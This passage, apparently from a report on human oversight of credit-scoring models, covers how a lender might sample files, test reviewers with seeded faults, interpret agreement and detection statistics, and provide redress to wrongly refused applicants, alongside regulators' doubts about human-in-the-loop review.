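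The lender should record why it chose each file and keep the results of the random sample separate, since mixing in the flagged files would make faults look far more common than they are. When a reviewer finds a new kind of fault in the random sample, model reviewers can try to write a rule for it. Software can then check all 1,000,000 files for that fault, which is too many for any reviewer to check.

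## Running the review and testing whether it works

Choosing files carefully achieves nothing if reviewers approve whatever the model recommended. The lender needs a procedure that gives reviewers a fair chance of noticing a fault, and a test that measures how often they do.

### What the reviewer sees first

At the invented lender, a reviewer might open a file and see the application, the credit record and the source of each figure, but not the default probability. The reviewer enters a provisional decision and a rough estimate of the risk. The software shows the model's output and its explanation only after that, and the reviewer then makes the final decision.

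The best evidence for this order comes from the apartment-pricing experiment in which people estimated the prices before learning there was a model. Seeing the formula afterward did them no measurable harm. The lender would still have to test the order on its own staff.

If a provisional judgement takes a minute, making one for all 20,000 reviews would take 333 hours, or a fifth of one reviewer's year (invented). The lender can save a quarter of that time by skipping this step for the 5,000 files that the tests flagged. Carla's file looks ordinary by itself, so a reviewer who saw only her file would probably refuse her and might then be reluctant to change their mind. It would be better to show the reviewer immediately which rule the output broke.

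The provisional decision shouldn't take effect by itself, since the fraud analysts raised more false alarms when they worked without the model's score.

### What the reviewer records

In the FCA experiment, many people who rightly challenged a decision gave the wrong reason. A form that asks for specific evidence would make it easier to send each challenge to someone who can deal with it.

| Ground for the challenge | What the reviewer adds | Who investigates |
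|---|---|---|
| An input is wrong | The right value and a document that shows it | Data staff |
| The output is illogical | The rule it breaks, or a changed input that exposes the problem | Model reviewers |
| The explanation doesn't match the model | The result of changing the cited input and scoring again | Staff who run the explanation software |
| The model lacks a relevant fact | The fact and its source | A senior case reviewer |

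Reviewers should also record what they checked when they agree with the model. Devin, in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, warns that human oversight may be "nominal rather than evidential" and wants firms to preserve the basis of each review they rely on. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) says that records of approvals and interventions can help a US bank show examiners that its oversight was effective.

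A reviewer can tick "income checked" without opening the payslip, so the software should log which documents the reviewer opened, what the screen displayed and which version of the model produced the output. Logging takes none of the reviewer's time, while typing notes for 30 seconds per file would add up to 167 hours a year.

### What the reviewer may change

The field studies support giving reviewers wide authority to correct facts and narrower authority to adjust outcomes. Suppliers made better credit decisions when they could act on private information, but many of the Chinese loan officers' changes reduced profit. The invented lender could let any reviewer use a document to correct an input, have the model score the file again, and hold any decision they can't explain. A reviewer would need a fact that the model lacks and a second reviewer's agreement to approve someone who is still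 above the 8% cut-off or refuse someone below it.

In an invented example, if reviewers proposed 1,000 such overrides a year, the second reviews would take about 100 hours. Second reviews also delay decisions, which matters in the US because lenders have a 30-day deadline for notifying applicants.

If only overrides need a second signature, agreeing with the model is less work than overriding it, which could discourage reviewers from intervening. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote in its June 2026 draft on AI practices that people need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The lender could reduce the difference in work by also sending a random share of agreements for a second review.

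### When one case should lead to a wider check

At the speed Biecek and colleagues reported, software could score a million files in about ten seconds, so one confirmed breach of a written rule is reason enough to search for others.

For vaguer challenges, waiting for several similar complaints before investigating would either cause too many false alarms or miss real faults. Suppose reviewers raise 600 false challenges a year on the random sample, spread evenly over 20 kinds of complaint, an average of 2.5 a month for each kind. If the lender investigated after three similar complaints in a month, chance alone would trigger an investigation of each kind in nearly half of all months. A threshold of eight would produce only about one false alarm a year across all 20 kinds. But the whole year's random sample contains only about six faulty files, so real faults alone could never reach that threshold.

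The lender therefore has to investigate challenges one at a time. At half an hour each, 600 false challenges would take 300 hours.

Pausing the model is much more disruptive than searching, so managers should decide in advance how many affected applicants would justify a pause. Similarly, the FSB draft generally favors setting thresholds for model performance before seeing the outputs, since a firm that waits can choose a threshold that its model passes.

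### Why the agreement rate isn't a test

Many lenders could easily report how often their reviewers agree with the model. The figure says very little about detection. Here are two invented reviewers who each check 20,000 random files, of which 40 are faulty:

| Reviewer | Faulty files challenged | Sound files challenged | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and catches every fault | 40 | 60 | 99.5% |
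| Challenges one file in 200 without reading it | 0 | 100 | 99.5% |

A high agreement rate may mean that the model rarely makes mistakes, that the reviewers rarely notice them, or both.

### Planting seeded cases

To measure how well reviewers catch faults, staff outside the review team can add known faults to past files. Two specialists check that a reviewer could find each fault from what is on the screen. The software then puts the files in the normal queue and blocks any resulting decision from reaching a customer. Reviewers should know that the lender plants such files, but not which ones they are.

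Suppose reviewers challenge 110 of 200 seeded cases, which is 55%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

d ± 1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / n)

Here d is the measured detection rate and n is the number of seeded cases. With d = 0.55 and n = 200, the margin is about 7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 48% to 62%. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

The overall rate also depends on which faults the lender planted. The 110 might break down like this (invented):

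| Fault | Planted | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income that contradicts the payslip | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| Missing card limit | 50 | 34 | 68% |
| Broken income rule | 50 | 22 | 44% |
| Wrong explanation | 50 | 8 | 16% |

A lender that planted only false incomes could report a 92% catch rate. Each row has a wide interval, about 30% to 58% for the income rule, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance. The lender should improve its checks on explanations before its checks on payslips.

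Comparing individual reviewers is harder. If ten people share the 200 cases and one of them catches 11 out of 20, the confidence interval for that person's catch rate is roughly 33% to 77%. It would be unfair to discipline anyone on that evidence.

The test also needs files that specialists have confirmed are sound, including some near the cut-off. If reviewers challenge 10 of 200 such files, their false-challenge rate is 5%, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 8%. Preparing the 200 faulty files at half an hour each would take 100 hours, and reviewing all 400 would take another 40. The total of 140 hours is modest compared with the other 2,000 hours of review, and the test would show whether those hours achieve anything.

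Seeding may make reviewers look better than they are. The lender's random sample has about six faulty files in 12,000. Adding the 200 seeded cases would raise the share of faulty files to about 1.7%, and people tend to catch a larger share of faults when faults are more common. Spreading the cases over a longer period would reduce this effect but delay the result. Invented faults may also be easier to recognize than real ones, so the lender should base some cases on faults it has found.

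### What other measures can add

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second review | Decisions that depend on who reviewed the file | Two reviewers can share a blind spot |
| Time per file | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the file | A good screen makes careful people faster |
| Override rate by reviewer | Someone who never objects, or objects constantly | Reviewers may receive different kinds of files |
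| Override rate by applicant group | Possible bias among reviewers | The model may make more mistakes about one group |

In a blind second review, another person judges the file without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Raw agreement can again look impressive for no good reason. Two people who each challenge 5% of files at random will agree on 90.5% of them, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

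kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 96% of files, kappa is about 0.58, so they are much more consistent than chance but still disagree on many of the files that at least one of them challenges.

The lender can also use the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose each reviewer finds 75 faults in the same 500 files, and 50 of those faults appear on both lists. If their chances of finding a fault were independent, the total would be about 75 × 75 / 50, or 112. Together they found 100, so the estimate is that they missed about 12. But if the files contain 150 faults, many of which neither reviewer would recognize, that estimate is far too low. Seeded cases don't have this problem, because the lender knows how many it planted.

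Review time is most useful for finding approvals worth checking again. It makes a poor target because reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else. The fraud analysts also showed that a fast review isn't necessarily careless.

To compare reviewers' override rates fairly, the lender should assign files at random. Even then, a reviewer whose true challenge rate is 5% could easily challenge anywhere from 15 to 35 of 500 files by chance. To test reviewers for bias, the lender can plant pairs of refusals that differ only in the applicant's first name and give the two copies to different reviewers. If reviewers challenge 50 of 100 refusals under men's names and 35 of 100 under women's, the model's treatment of real men and women can't explain the difference.

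The FSB draft recommends tracking overrides, analysing their patterns and assessing whether the overseers are effective, but it doesn't set a pass mark. US bank supervisors may have limited grounds to act on a poor result. According to Crowell & Moring, OCC and FDIC standards that took effect in November 2026 let examiners issue a formal finding, called a matter requiring attention, only for an actual legal violation or an imprudent practice that meets financial-risk criteria. A detection rate of 10% might not qualify unless it led to such a violation or practice.

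### From one challenge to redress

Suppose the invented lender hadn't yet written its income rule when a reviewer met Carla's file in the random sample. The reviewer wonders why someone on £52,000 with moderate debts is above the cut-off, lowers the income to £40,000 and scores the file again. The default probability falls from 8.9% to 7.4%. The lender then takes these steps (all results are invented):

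1. It holds Carla's refusal, and a model reviewer reproduces the result with the same version of the model.
2. Software lowers the incomes of all 300,000 applicants the lender has refused since the model went live nine months ago. Ten lower incomes each means 3 million scores, which takes about 30 seconds. The search finds 900 people who would have passed on a lower income.
3. The lender holds any new refusals of this kind, about 100 a month, until it has corrected the model.
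4. Model builders add an input for contract work and retrain the model so that risk can't rise with income. Independent model reviewers run the full set of rule tests and check accuracy.
5. The corrected model scores the 900 files again. It puts 640 people, including Carla, at or below 8% and leaves 260 above it.

The lender should contact the 640 applicants itself, since most have no reason to suspect a mistake and won't appeal. It needs current information before lending to them, because some may have lost their jobs in the past nine months. Someone who can no longer afford the card may still have a claim. If she borrowed £2,000 elsewhere at 35% a year instead of 22%, the refusal cost her about £195 in extra interest over nine months.

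The other 260 would still have been refused, but their letters may have given the wrong reasons, so the lender should send corrected ones. The lender must also decide what to do about borrowers who passed under the old model but are now above the cut-off. Closing the account of someone who has kept up with payments would penalize them for the lender's mistake.

The lender could rescore all 300,000 refusals with the corrected model. That would pick up anyone the search missed, but also many people near the cut-off who pass only because any two models differ slightly. The lender would need to compare the files to find out which results the fault had changed.

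Afterwards, the lender adds the income rule to the automatic tests and copies of Carla's file to the seeded cases. In the UK, it might also have to report the fault. The FCA has said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

### The case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and so avoid the question of whether to use the algorithm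 at all.

Green wrote about governments, but his argument applies fairly well to lenders. A lender whose reviewers catch 10% of faults can still tell applicants that a person reviews its decisions. Green proposes making the institution justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. Seeded cases would provide some of that evidence. They can't show whether a lender should use a particular model, because reviewers could do well on the test even if a simpler model would have avoided most of the faults.

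The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes a different objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

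A reviewer with 100 files a day and less than five minutes for each is in a similar position. Good records could add to the problem because Carla's refusal would have the reviewer's name on it, so the log should also show what was on the screen and how many files the reviewer had that day. If most reviewers miss the same seeded fault, managers should change the screen or the workload before blaming anyone.

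Some financial regulators also have doubts about human review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reports that Bank of England and FSB executives thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. (Another version of the article names Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the FSB.) The regulators warned that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and wanted firms to assign responsibility for the whole process.

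Discussing trading and payments in June, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026). Firms had expressed similar doubts at the Bank's roundtables in late 2025, where several participants called for more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails (Bank of England, *Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Those firms would benefit from cheaper oversight, so their view deserves some caution.

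None of these warnings was about credit scoring. A credit model gives one number per applicant, which is easier to check than a long text or a chain of actions. But the objection to checking outputs one by one applies to the invented lender, which reviews only 2% of its decisions and whose reviewers can't see the fault in Carla's case from her file alone.

### Replies to the objections

Appeals are the clearest reason to keep people involved, because the applicant brings evidence that the lender didn't have. Nadia knows her card limit, and a self-employed applicant might explain that her income is uneven because her work is seasonal. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) calls the ability to challenge rejections crucial, since models that use alternative data may still make mistakes. Green's doubts about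 whether people can supervise an algorithm apply less to appeals, because the reviewer only has to check a specific claim.

People can also know things that applicants haven't put in writing. The German bank employee, for example, recognized that a severance payment would cover a customer until his pension began. This argument is weaker for an online card lender whose reviewers never speak to applicants.

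Someone also has to answer for the decision. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported that a European Banking Authority official wanted human bankers always to be able to explain to customers and regulators how banks use AI. This is compatible with the doubts about checking every output, because a lender can hold a manager accountable without having a person approve each decision. But that manager needs the power to change the model. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* notes that firms typically split accountability for AI among departments such as technology, compliance and risk, so a reviewer's challenge may not reach anyone who can act on it.

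The most common reply is that human review should be one layer among several. When a firm can't fully explain a model, the FSB draft lists increased human oversight alongside limits on use, comparison with other models, stress tests and more extensive validation. If these aren't enough, it says the firm considers a more explainable model, even one that performs worse. The UK's AI Consortium, an expert group convened by the Bank of England and FCA, combined human review with adversarial testing and auditable records in a case study on generative AI (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). The FSB's final guidance of October 2026 strengthened its recommendations on agentic AI, adding that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

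Adding layers helps only if the lender arranges them well. Suppose the invented lender's tests flag 75% of its logic faults and reviewers catch 51% of the faults they see. If reviewers see only the flagged files and can clear a flag on their own, the lender stops about 38% of its logic faults (0.75 × 0.51), because reviewers clear about half of the faults that the tests flagged.

If the lender instead holds every flagged decision until a model reviewer has explained or corrected the output, it could stop close to 75%, but it would also delay the 3,500 applicants a year whose flagged decisions were sound. Case reviewers could then spend their time on appeals and the random sample, where they may find faults that the tests miss.
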